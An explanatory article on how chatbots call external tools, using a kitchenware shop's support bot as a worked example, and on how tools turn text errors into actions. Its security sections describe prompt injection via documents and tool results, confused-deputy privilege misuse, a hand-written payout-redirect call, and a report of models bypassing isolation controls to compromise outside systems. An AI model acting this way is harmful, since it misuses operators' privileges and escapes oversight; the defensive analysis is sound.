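# Why Chatbots Built on Language Models Use External Tools, and How Tools Change the Risk

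## The parts of a tool-using chatbot and how a tool call runs

A chatbot on a company's website combines a language model with ordinary software. The model takes in text and produces text. A host program assembles the model's input, reads its output and shows the user an answer. Most of these chatbots also have tools, which are functions that the host program runs when the model's output names them, such as a document search, a database query, a calculator or a code interpreter.

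Tools make chatbots more useful, but they also make their mistakes more harmful. A chatbot without tools can tell a customer the wrong refund policy. If the same chatbot has access to a database and an email account, wrong text can also change a record or be emailed to a stranger. Some security researchers go further and argue that tools turn faults in generated text into faults in databases, servers and networks. Whether they are right depends largely on the components between the model's text and the action.

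### What the model does and what the host program does

A language model is a trained mathematical function. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until a stop marker comes up. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes this process as a function from a context $c$ to an output $y$. The context is everything the model receives for that output: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and sometimes images. The model keeps nothing between runs, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the bare model as a "stateless text-completion engine". A chatbot seems to remember an earlier message because the host program has sent that message to the model again.

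Microsoft's programming tutorial *Use the functions tool* gives a very simple example of how the model and the application divide the work. A user types "Hello", and the application displays the model's reply directly. The user then types "What time is it?" The model has no clock, so it outputs the name of a function, get_time. The application's code runs that function and returns the result to the model, which then produces a second output containing the time.

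Engineers call the host program a harness, a scaffold, a framework or middleware, and they disagree about what it includes. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides it into eight functions: planning the steps, managing context and memory, exposing tools, supplying standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, checking and logging, and keeping long runs going. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines it by four elements: a loop, a tool interface, context management, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The longer list is more useful for assessing risk because it separates permissions (what the program may do without asking anyone) from the sandbox (which files and networks running code can reach), and either can fail while the other still works.

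The same model can perform much better in one host program than in another. Gertler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on SWE-Bench Mobile, a programming test, in the host program OpenCode and 12% in another, Cursor. The test had only 50 tasks, so the gap is about five tasks, and the comparison did not control for how much computing each run used. But other comparisons also found large differences. GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks on CORE-Bench with a host program written for that test and 6.7% with a general-purpose one.

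Safety results can also change with the host program and its instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised outside systems. On a test that OpenAI developed afterwards, the models' measured tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with a production host program and instructions instead of the research set-up. This figure comes from one preliminary test and combines the effects of the software and the instructions.

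### A shop's support chatbot

Consider an online shop that sells kitchenware and offers a support chatbot to customers who have logged in. The chatbot has four tools.

| Tool | What the model supplies | What the host program does |
|---|---|---|
| search_documents | a search phrase | searches the shop's policies and manuals and returns passages |
| look_up_order | an order number | reads that order from the order database |
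| run_code | a short program | runs it and returns whatever it prints |
| send_email | recipient, subject and text | sends the message from the shop's support address |

Real products look much like this. *Building effective agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists customer support as one of two especially promising uses, with tools that look up order histories and help articles and issue refunds. Researchers also use shops to test chatbots. In *τ-bench* (2024), a chatbot serves simulated customers under a written policy and can reach the shop's database only through a fixed set of functions. The customer never sees the chatbot's calls to those functions or the results they return. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) runs a successor test, τ²-bench, with a limit of 30 turns per conversation.

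### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a customer writes that one of the four mugs in order 48213 arrived broken, and asks how much money will come back.

The host program builds a context from the shop's instructions, descriptions of the four tools, the conversation so far and the new message, and sends it to the model. Each tool description contains a name, a sentence or two of plain English about what the function does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types. The context does not include the function's code. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model receives only the schema and, later, the result.

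Tool descriptions take up room in the context. When a request to Claude Opus 5.5 includes any tools, Anthropic adds 286 tokens of instructions on top of the descriptions, according to its guide *Tool use with Claude*. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, recommends starting a turn with fewer than 20 functions. The host program can also forbid tools for a particular turn, require one, or permit only some of them.

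Then the model runs. AI companies train their models to write, where one of the tools would help, a structured request in place of a sentence for the customer. That request is the tool call. In the shop it might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "look_up_order",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "48213" }
}
```

At this point the call is only text, which the model produced token by token like any other output, and nothing has happened to the database. This is easiest to see in the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, where the tool descriptions, the customer's message and the call are all in one long string. The model writes a header with the function's name, then the arguments, then a special marker that signals a tool call. The software running the model stops generating when it reaches that marker. Developers who use a model through a company's online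 interface never see the string, because the interface splits it into separate fields.

The host program now parses the call, picking out the tool's name, the arguments and the identifier. An agreed format makes this easy. Anthropic advises programmers that if they are writing pattern-matching code to extract a decision from the model's prose, that decision should have been a tool call.

Next, the host program checks that the named tool exists and that the order number is present and is a string. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer a strict mode that makes the model's output fit the schema, so arguments cannot be missing or have the wrong type. But the values can still be wrong. In Anthropic's example, a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, and the model may fill in New York, which produces a valid call about a city the user never mentioned. Similarly, an order number can have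 the right form and belong to somebody else. OpenAI recommends that developers not make the model fill in values they already know. If the customer opened the chat from the page for order 48213, the host program can supply the number itself, and the tool doesn't need that argument.

If a call fails validation, the host program can continue the conversation by sending an error message back as the tool result. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will then retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user.

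The shop may not want to run every well-formed call. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a host program that allows each proposed call, denies it, or asks a human first. The decision depends on the tool, its arguments and the current mode. In read-only mode, for example, the program denies any call that would change something. The shop could let order lookups run freely but hold emails to unfamiliar addresses until a member of staff approves them. Such a check exists only if someone writes it. OpenAI's teaching example runs any call whose name matches its function, with no further check, which is harmless because the function only returns horoscopes.

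Now the host program executes the call. It runs its own look_up_order function, which connects to the order database with the shop's username and password, reads one record and hands it back. The host program wraps the record as a tool result:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "result": {
    "item": "mug",
    "quantity": 4,
    "unit_price": 12.50,
    "delivery_charge": 4.80
  }
}
```

The identifier ties each result to its call, because one output can contain several calls. The host program adds the call and the result to the context and runs the model again. Field names and message formats differ between companies. OpenAI gives a tool result its own role, while Anthropic puts it inside a message with the user role. In both formats the result becomes part of the model's context, so instructions that an outsider has planted in a document or record can reach the model. This attack is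 called prompt injection.

Once the order record is in the context, the model calls search_documents, which returns a passage from the refund policy. Under the policy, the shop refunds a damaged item in full, plus that item's share of the delivery charge. The model then calls run_code with one line of arithmetic, 12.50 + 4.80 / 4, which returns 13.7. Next, it calls send_email with a confirmation for the customer. The fifth output gives the refund as £13.70 and includes a note that a confirmation is on its way. It contains no call, so the host program displays it as the final answer. A person still has to send the money because the chatbot has no tool for payments.

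The customer asked one question and got one reply. To produce that reply, the model ran five times, and the shop's software acted four times between those runs.

### The loop in notation

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, set out this loop in symbols, and a slightly fuller version of their notation fits the shop. Let $H_n$ be the history after $n$ tool calls, that is, the ordered list of messages that make up the context. Each message has a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and some content. Let $a_n = (f, q)$ be the next tool call, where $f$ is the tool and $q$ the argument. Let $o_n = f(q)$ be the result that the tool returns. Then

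$$H_{n+1} = H_n + a_n + o_n$$

where the plus sign means "append at the end". In the shop, $H_0$ holds the instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's question. The first call $a_0$ is look_up_order with the argument 48213, $o_0$ is the order record, and $H_1$ is everything so far. Four rounds lead to $H_4$, from which the model produces the answer.

Zhao and colleagues' formula appends only the tool's result to the context. Commercial interfaces require the call as well. The older *ReAct* (2022), which formalized the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing, also includes the call, because it defines the context as a sequence of alternating observations and actions.

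In this scheme, the model only produces $a_n$. The host program computes $f(q)$, writes down $H_{n+1}$, and ends the loop when an output contains no tool call or when a step budget runs out. The budget is a counter in the host program's code.

The history also grows with each round. The order record, including any mistake in it, is still in the context three rounds later when the model writes the email. Host programs trim long histories, and de Macedo lists deciding what enters and leaves the context as one of the defining tasks of a harness. A newer arrangement, OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, departs further from the formula. The model writes a short program that makes several tool calls, filters the intermediate results and passes on a reduced version. One model output can therefore produce many calls, and most of the results never enter $H$.

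### Fixed chains, agents and two ways to retrieve

The shop's chatbot is an agent, meaning a model running in a loop, whose outputs determine which tool runs next and whether the loop continues. Many products are simpler, such as fixed chains, in which a programmer writes the sequence of steps in advance and the model fills in one or two parts. Anthropic makes the same distinction between "predefined code paths" and systems in which the model directs the process, and recommends the simplest arrangement that works. It says that for many applications, a single model call with retrieved documents and some examples in the context is usually enough.

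*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical chain. A user types a question into a web page. The framework inserts the question into a template and sends it to the model, which returns code that would answer it. The framework then runs the code, and the page displays the output. The chain calls the model once and runs code once, with no loop. But the user's question influences code that runs on the company's server, so a chain can be just as exposed as an agent when the code runs. In an agent, the result of one action also affects the choice of the next, so the programmer can't list the possible sequences of actions in advance.

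Definitions of "agent" vary. De Macedo does not count a single pass or a fixed pipeline as an agent, while *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* treats a single model call as the limiting case of one. In practice, many systems fall in between. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, observe a shift towards designs in which developers specify the permitted states and transitions and the model makes local decisions within them. The label matters less than which outputs the host program will act on and how many times in a row it will do so.

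Retrieval means fetching documents or records into the context before the model answers, and it can similarly be started by either the host program or the model. The host program can automatically search the policy documents for passages similar to the customer's message and paste the best few into the context before the model runs. This involves no tool call and no choice by the model. Alternatively, the model can request retrieval with a query it writes after reading the question, as the shop's model does through search_documents.

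Automatic retrieval and searches requested by the model can return different passages. Automatic retrieval starts from the customer's own words, "mug" and "broken", while the model might search for "damaged goods refund" and try another phrase if that finds nothing useful. If a developer removes every tool from the chatbot, the model can no longer request searches, but automatic retrieval still puts documents into the context, regardless of who wrote them.

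### Who executes, and with whose credentials

When a chatbot searches the web or runs code, the model only requests the action, and another program carries it out. Saying that the chatbot did it is fair as a description of the whole product, but it hides this step, which is the one that matters for security. Anthropic tells developers, "The model never runs anything on its own." Jin and colleagues build their system around the same split, in which the model proposes actions and the host program authorises and executes them. They assume that the host is trustworthy and treat the model as an unreliable decision-maker that may misunderstand a policy or follow hostile text, though without any malice of its own.

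The shop or another company can run the program that executes a call. The shop's own machines run look_up_order, but Anthropic offers web search and code execution tools that run on its servers. Those servers run the calls in a loop that usually finishes before the shop's software receives anything, and the response includes a record of what ran. If the shop used this service for run_code, the refund arithmetic would run on Anthropic's hardware, separate from the machine that holds the database password.

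A tool call uses the credentials of the program that executes it. When look_up_order runs, the host program connects to the order database through an account that the shop created for its chatbot. Neither the customer nor the model has an account there, and the database allows whatever the chatbot's account permits. What a program may read, change or contact is called its privilege. If the chatbot's account can read every order, a call with another customer's order number succeeds unless the host program checks that the order belongs to the person who is logged in. The shop can add an instruction against such lookups to the context, but the model may not follow it, and Jin and colleagues do not accept natural-language instructions as a reliable security boundary.

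The risk also depends on what the receiving component does with the text. A sink is a component that interprets what it receives as a command, such as a database engine, a shell or a code interpreter. The shop's run_code tool passes the model's text directly to a sink. The look_up_order tool is less risky because the model supplies only an order number, which the host program inserts as a value into a query that the shop's programmers wrote. If the model wrote the whole query in SQL, the usual language for databases, the database engine would treat the model's output as a command. The send_email tool doesn't pass the message body to a sink, because a mail server only delivers it. That tool is dangerous because it has the privilege to contact any address.

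Liu and colleagues' software reads a framework's source code and traces chains of function calls from the functions that accept a user's prompt to the sinks, the hazardous functions that execute code. In LangChain, a popular framework, one such chain starts at a function for asking questions about a table of data and ends at Python's exec, which runs whatever code it receives.

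## Why chatbots are given calculators, databases, search and code interpreters

The shop could avoid most of these risks by deleting all four tools, but its chatbot would be much less useful. It would sometimes get long calculations wrong, it would have no information from after its training, and it couldn't see anyone's order or do anything except write a reply. Better models are already reducing the calculation errors, but they can't do much about the other limitations.

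### What a model lacks without tools

A calculator multiplies 48,217 by 9,634 in one exact operation and returns 464,522,578. A model without a calculator has to produce the answer as text. If it writes out the method that schools teach, it multiplies each of the five digits by each of the four and then adds up the columns, which comes to roughly thirty small steps. One wrong step usually spoils the answer. If each step is right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, then the chance that all $n$ steps are right is $p^n$. For thirty steps at 99% each,

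$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$$

so the model would get about a quarter of such multiplications wrong. At 99.9% per step it would get 97% of them right, but a calculation with 300 steps would bring the figure back down to 74%. These numbers are only an illustration. A real model's errors are not independent, and a model that checks its work can catch some of them. Still, a longer calculation gives the model more chances to slip, while a program with exact whole-number arithmetic is as reliable on twenty digits as on two. With such a program, the model only has to copy the numbers into the call correctly and pick the right operation.

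A model's knowledge also stops where its training data stops. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, gives a cutoff of June 2026. Anthropic published the card on 1 September, when the model's knowledge was already a couple of months out of date. If the shop changed its refund policy in August, the model could not work out the new policy by reasoning.

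Models also misremember things from before the cutoff. The AA-Omniscience test measures this with factual questions on 41 topics, which models answer without web access. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57 on the public questions. Right and wrong answers can't add up to more than 100%, so at most 21.5% of its responses were wrong, and fewer if it declined any questions. The questions are hard, but a support desk could not accept an error rate close to that maximum. A tool that searches the web or just the shop's manuals lets the model work from a passage in its context instead of from memory.

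Private and live records are a harder limit. Suppose two versions of the shop are identical except that the courier delivered order 48213 this morning in one, and the parcel is still in a depot in the other. If the customer types the same message in both, the model receives the same context and computes the same probabilities, so no model, however capable, can reliably give the right answer in both. A database lookup solves the problem by putting a different record into each context.

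Databases also do work that would be wasteful to do in text. Suppose the shop's manager wants the average refund across 20,000 orders, and each order record takes up 60 tokens. The records total 1.2 million tokens, but *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives a limit of one million tokens for Anthropic's newest Fable model. A database can compute the average and return a single number.

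Finally, a model can't act. It can write a perfect confirmation email, but the email goes nowhere until some program sends it.

A code interpreter is the most general of these tools because the chatbot's developers don't have to foresee each operation. A simple calculator can only add, subtract, multiply and divide, while an interpreter can do whatever the model can express as a program, including sorting a spreadsheet or measuring the bars in a chart.

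### Retrieval, written programs and Toolformer

Researchers first worked on these limits separately. In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues coined the term "retrieval-augmented generation". Their system converted a question into a list of numbers, found the Wikipedia passages whose lists were closest to it, and gave those passages to a model that wrote the answer. Because part of the system's knowledge was in an index outside the model, the researchers could update its answers by swapping in a newer copy of Wikipedia, without retraining the model.

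In 2022, Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced program-aided language models. They prompted a model to write the solution to a word problem as a short Python program, which an interpreter then ran. The shop's refund calculation, 12.50 + 4.80 / 4, is a simple example of the same approach. The model translates the words into operations and the interpreter does the arithmetic, so larger numbers hardly make the problem harder.

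In both designs, people decided in advance which tool the system would use. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted the model to choose tools itself, and to learn how without large numbers of human-written examples. They gave GPT-J, a fairly small model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a separate question-answering system.

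The training data came from ordinary web pages. Given a handful of examples for each tool, GPT-J marked places in the pages where a call might help and generated the calls. The researchers' software then ran them. Many were useless, so the researchers used the model's own ability to predict text to pick out the good ones automatically.

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the tokens of a web page and let $i$ be the position of a proposed call. The loss

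$$L_i(\mathbf{z}) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i} \log p(x_j \mid \mathbf{z}, x_{1:j-1})$$

measures how badly the model predicts the text from position $i$ onwards when it also sees some extra text $\mathbf{z}$. The weights $w$ fall from 1/3 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth and are zero after that, so a call has to help with the next few words. The software computed the loss in three conditions: with the call and its result, with the call but no result, and with no call at all. Write $L^+_i$ for the loss with the result, and $L^-_i$ for the lower of the other two. The software kept a call only if

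$$L^-_i - L^+_i \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool. They included the condition without a result because a question can give away part of its own answer. This way, a call survived only if the tool's result was useful.

For example, one page gave the approximate length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres. Just before the figure, GPT-J generated a question for the question-answering tool about the river's length, and the tool returned the same figure. This made the next words much easier to predict, lowering the loss by 2.08. On another page, about catching a "fast train to success", GPT-J generated a Wikipedia search that returned a passage about a 1971 pop single. The passage had nothing to do with the page, but it still lowered the loss by 0.92. The filter was therefore noisy, and it also favoured results that matched the web page, whether or not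 the page was right.

The researchers then trained GPT-J further on the same pages with the surviving calls written into them, producing Toolformer. To measure what the tools added, they tested Toolformer once with calls allowed and once with calls blocked. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each test, along with results for OpenAI's GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger and had no tools.

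| Test | Toolformer, calls blocked | Toolformer, calls allowed | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Arithmetic word problems (MAWPS) | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| Completing a factual statement (T-REx) | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| General questions (WebQuestions) | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Questions that depend on today's date | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

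The calculator more than doubled the small model's scores on word problems, putting it far ahead of GPT-3. Wikipedia search, which the model used for general questions and trivia, helped much less. Schick and colleagues put this down partly to the search engine, which often returned poor matches, and partly to the model's inability to rephrase a query or look further down the results. GPT-3 did better on trivia, perhaps because a larger model stores more facts. Its size helped much less with arithmetic and didn't help it know the date.

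The same team repeated the experiment on four smaller models. Most tools made little difference to the smallest ones, and tools began to help only at around 775 million parameters. Above that size, the models improved both with and without tools, but they still did much better with them.

### Scores with and without tools in 2026

Current models are far stronger than GPT-J, and AI companies have published scores for the same model with and without tools. Many of these scores are for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists. R&D World (2026) collected the figures for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from the companies' documents, and those for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic. The last column gives the gain as a share of the questions the model got wrong without tools.

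| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 10% |

Tools helped every model, but they generally helped stronger models less. The exact rate at which the benefit shrinks doesn't mean much, because OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests, and Anthropic's September figures for Mythos 5 differ slightly from the June ones (57.8% and 63.8%).

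The exam is also a poor test of search, because its questions are meant to be ones a quick internet search won't answer. Anthropic made searching harder still by blocking websites known to discuss the exam, having another model review the transcripts, and marking an answer wrong if the tested model had found it on such a site. "With tools" meant web search, page fetching and code execution together, so the scores don't separate the value of looking things up from the value of calculating.

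Tools now help very little in mathematics. On ArXivMath, which turns recent research results into problems with a definite answer, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. It attempted each of the 49 problems four times in each condition, so the difference was five correct answers out of 196 attempts. Some of the source papers may have been in the model's training data, which would raise both scores.

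Two benchmarks test how well models work with images. Chartography consists of 100 tasks on specialised charts, such as wind roses and survival curves. In BenchCAD, the model is given pictures of a machine part and writes a program that builds the part in three dimensions. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the model's shape overlaps with the original part. In the versions with tools, the model could crop the images and run code.

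| Model | Chartography without / with tools | BenchCAD without / with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% / 83.0% | 0.366 / 0.821 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% / 84.2% | 0.376 / 0.675 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% / 86.2% | 0.437 / 0.843 |

On the charts, tools removed about three quarters of Fable 5.1's errors. Opus 5 with tools scored almost twice as high as the stronger Fable 5.1 without them. On the machine parts, a model that can run its program can also look at the resulting shape and correct it. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to this.

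Longer reasoning may be a weak substitute for tools on some tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

### Do stronger models still need tools?

The shrinking gains from tools on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that models will need tools less as they improve. This is partly true for calculation, since a model that can solve nine in ten research-level mathematics problems unaided does not need a code interpreter to work out a refund of £13.70.

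But a model that can do a task may not get it right every time. The five best models in the test by Kelly and colleagues answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. The questions don't include long multiplication as such, but a shop handling thousands of refunds needs this kind of consistency, and a calculator provides it at little expense.

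Reasoning also takes time and money. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 takes nearly four minutes to begin its answer and averages 44 minutes and $26.54 per task in Artificial Analysis's index, according to the company. Most chatbots would run at a much lower setting, but a developer who can get an exact answer from one line of code still has little reason to pay for pages of written arithmetic. Anthropic similarly found that letting the model crop and analyse chart images with code could be much more cost-effective than having it think for longer.

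Stronger models can also get more out of a tool. On BenchCAD, tools added 0.299 to Fable 5's score and 0.406 to Fable 5.1's, even though Fable 5.1 already scored higher without them. Some of the most advanced work also requires outside software. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means writing it in a language that a separate program can check line by line, so the result depends on the checker as well as the model.

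Memory for facts is improving less steadily. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5 scored 40 on AA-Omniscience, seven points above the previous leader. But in Anthropic's tests, the newer Mythos 5.1 did no better than Mythos 5. It attempted more questions, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. More frequent training would shorten the gap between the training cutoff and the present, but it could not cover a policy that the shop changed this morning.

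For live data, private records and action, the objection fails altogether. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't give the right answer to both of the customers who sent identical messages about different parcels. But the model doesn't always need a tool of its own to get the missing information. The host program can add today's date to every context, and it can add the record for order 48213 if the customer opened the chat from that order's page. A tool is worth having when nobody can tell in advance which record or document the conversation will require. Similarly, the shop's software could send a confirmation after every refund without any input from the model. The model needs send_email only if its output determines who gets a message and what the message contains.

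### What tools cost

Every tool call adds a wait for the tool and usually another run of the model. The shop's refund took five runs instead of one. If the context is 10,000 tokens long, the four extra runs send 40,000 more tokens to the model, which costs 32 cents at Anthropic's price of $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis lists a 98% discount for text that Anthropic's servers have stored from an earlier request, which would bring the cost below one cent, but the customer would still wait through all five runs.

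The model may also fail to use the right tool. Schick and colleagues wrote questions that require the current date, such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago. Toolformer called its calendar on only 54.8% of them. It used the translator on 7.3% of questions in Hindi, compared with at least 63.8% for the other languages. Small changes in wording could also affect whether it called a tool.

Those figures describe a small model from 2023 and are little guide to how often a current one errs, but the underlying trade-off remains. At its ordinary setting, Toolformer called a tool on 40.3% of the factual statements in T-REx, and it tended not to call one for statements it could complete correctly without help. When the researchers made it much more likely to call a tool, it did so on 98.1% of the statements. Its score rose from 47.8% to 53.5%, but it was no longer selective. Each unnecessary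 call takes time and adds text to the context.

A tool can also return bad information. If the shop leaves last year's refund policy in its document index, search_documents may fetch it, and the chatbot will then give a customer the wrong terms, taken from a real document. The chatbot can also misreport a correct result. Anthropic checks whether its models misrepresent files, tool results and earlier messages, and found that Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous models.

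An exact tool can make a mistake look more credible. One of the web pages used for Toolformer described 85 patients, who made up 23% of a larger group. GPT-J proposed dividing 85 by 23, and the calculator correctly returned 3.70, which meant nothing in that context. The filter gave the call a score of −0.02 because the result did not help to predict the rest of the sentence. A chatbot in use has no such filter, because the rest of its sentence has not been written yet and so can't be used to check the result.

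## The argument that a fault in text becomes a fault in infrastructure

A miscalculated refund costs the shop a few pounds. Security researchers worry more about a customer or a stranger who uses the chatbot to reach systems that the shop never opened to them. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes this as a shift from incorrect text to incorrect actions. The argument behind it has four premises:

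1. Some of the text in the model's context comes from a person who should not control the system.
2. That text can change the model's output.
3. The host program turns the model's output into action.
4. The action runs with privileges that the person lacks.

If all four hold, that person can sometimes use those privileges.

The shop's order lookup meets all four premises if its database account can read every order. A logged-in customer can then get the delivery address on order 48214, which somebody else placed, by asking for it. The customer doesn't have to trick the model, because looking up the order is a sensible response to the question in its context.

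The conclusion includes the word "sometimes" because a model's output varies, so a message that fails once may work on the next attempt. If $n$ independent attempts each work with probability $q$, the chance that at least one works is $1-(1-q)^n$. At 1% per attempt, 500 attempts give a 99.3% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and the shop could block a customer after a run of suspicious calls, but a low success rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying.

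### Removing one premise at a time

An outsider can steer the model this way only if they can put text into its context. A tool that only the shop's accountants use, on figures they typed themselves, takes in almost no outside text. But customers type into a public chatbot, and many internal tools also read something from outside, such as a supplier's invoice or the note a customer left with an order.

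The second premise is harder to remove, because a chatbot whose output didn't depend on the customer's message would be useless. Developers can only try to stop unwanted influence, such as a sentence in a product review that overrides the shop's instructions. Models vary widely in how often they follow such sentences. But even a model that never followed them would still act on the customer's message, for example by looking up order 48214 when the customer asks about it.

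Without the third premise, the model's output would be only text on a screen, and the shop would lose its lookups and emails. The shop could instead remove the premise for a single input to a tool call. If the host program fills in the order number itself, the customer's words can still trigger a lookup but can't determine whose order it returns.

Removing the fourth premise does the most good for the least loss of function. If the database returns only the logged-in customer's orders, a customer who talks the model into any lookup will see only what is already on their account page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends the more general rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing.

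The relevant party is whoever wrote the text, who may not be the user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal condition for the simpler case, where the user oversteps. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource. The agent misuses its privileges when

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin \mathbf{R} \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in \mathbf{R}$$

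as when an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access for everyone's salary. Now suppose a stranger emails the shop's manager, and the manager's assistant program reads the message and forwards private files to the stranger. The manager was entitled to open those files, so the condition doesn't hold, yet the stranger has them. To cover this case, $s_{user}$ has to become the author of the text that prompted the action.

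The last two premises hold in common software unless a developer intervenes. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let developers limit which tools the model can request. By default, none of them checks whether a particular call, with its account number or amount, is allowed. In a test with a mock payment system, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a model output by hand that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's standard code executed it. A separate checking program refused the same call because the attacker's account was missing from a list of approved accounts, which the model could not edit.

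The test used handwritten output, so it doesn't measure how easily a model would produce that output, but it does separate the weakness in the host program from the weakness in the model. Mellafe Zuvic also points out that a model with a hidden behaviour trained into it could produce the same call without any hostile text in its context. A check on the call would catch that too.

### The confused deputy

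A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges gets it to use them on their behalf. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The company gave the compiler permission to write to any file in its directory so that it could record statistics in a file there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the bills.

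Hardy argues that the code that wrote the debugging output was not to blame, because it was correct until Tymshare granted the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

The shop's chatbot (the model and host program together) is in the same position as the compiler. Its database account corresponds to the compiler's permission over the directory, and order 48214 corresponds to the billing file. In both cases, a person without access to something gave its name to a program that had access.

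Tymshare first added a way for programs to choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant access to it. A customer gives the compiler a capability for an output file, and can't give it one for the billing file without already having it. The shop could do something similar by giving look_up_order a connection that opens only the logged-in customer's records. The lookup would then fail every time the model wrote 48214.

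This remedy works less well for the manager's assistant, which needs to read private files and send email. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data while fetching web pages, the traditional problem is that it is unclear whom the deputy is serving, but with an agent it can also be unclear what that person intended. This is because the user's request and a stranger's instructions arrive in the same context. The assistant may therefore have only the capabilities its user meant to give it and still use them for the wrong purpose.

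### Old flaws or a new one?

Researchers disagree about whether any of this is new. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) argue that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a weakness web programmers have known about for years, rather than creating the weakness itself. They sort the attacks by where the model's output ends up.

| Sink | Classical flaw | Possible consequence |
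|---|---|---|
| Database engine | SQL injection | An outsider reads or changes records |
| Browser page | Cross-site scripting | A script runs in the user's logged-in session |
| Template engine, which fills in pages on the server | Server-side template injection | An outsider runs commands on the server |
| Tool that runs system commands | Command injection | An outsider runs commands with the tool's privileges |
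| Record lookup with no ownership check | Insecure direct object reference | A customer sees other people's records |
| Assistant's stored memory | Cross-site request forgery | A website plants a false "memory" that the model uses later |
| Parser for XML, a data format | External entity injection | The server discloses its files or contacts internal services |
| Tool that fetches web addresses | Server-side request forgery | An outsider reaches services inside the company's network |

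This list uses "sink" loosely, since a record lookup or a memory store doesn't interpret its input as a command. The evidence is also uneven. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found published examples for five of the eight rows and constructed the other three, for memory, XML and web addresses, by analogy. Of those three, they tested only the web address example.

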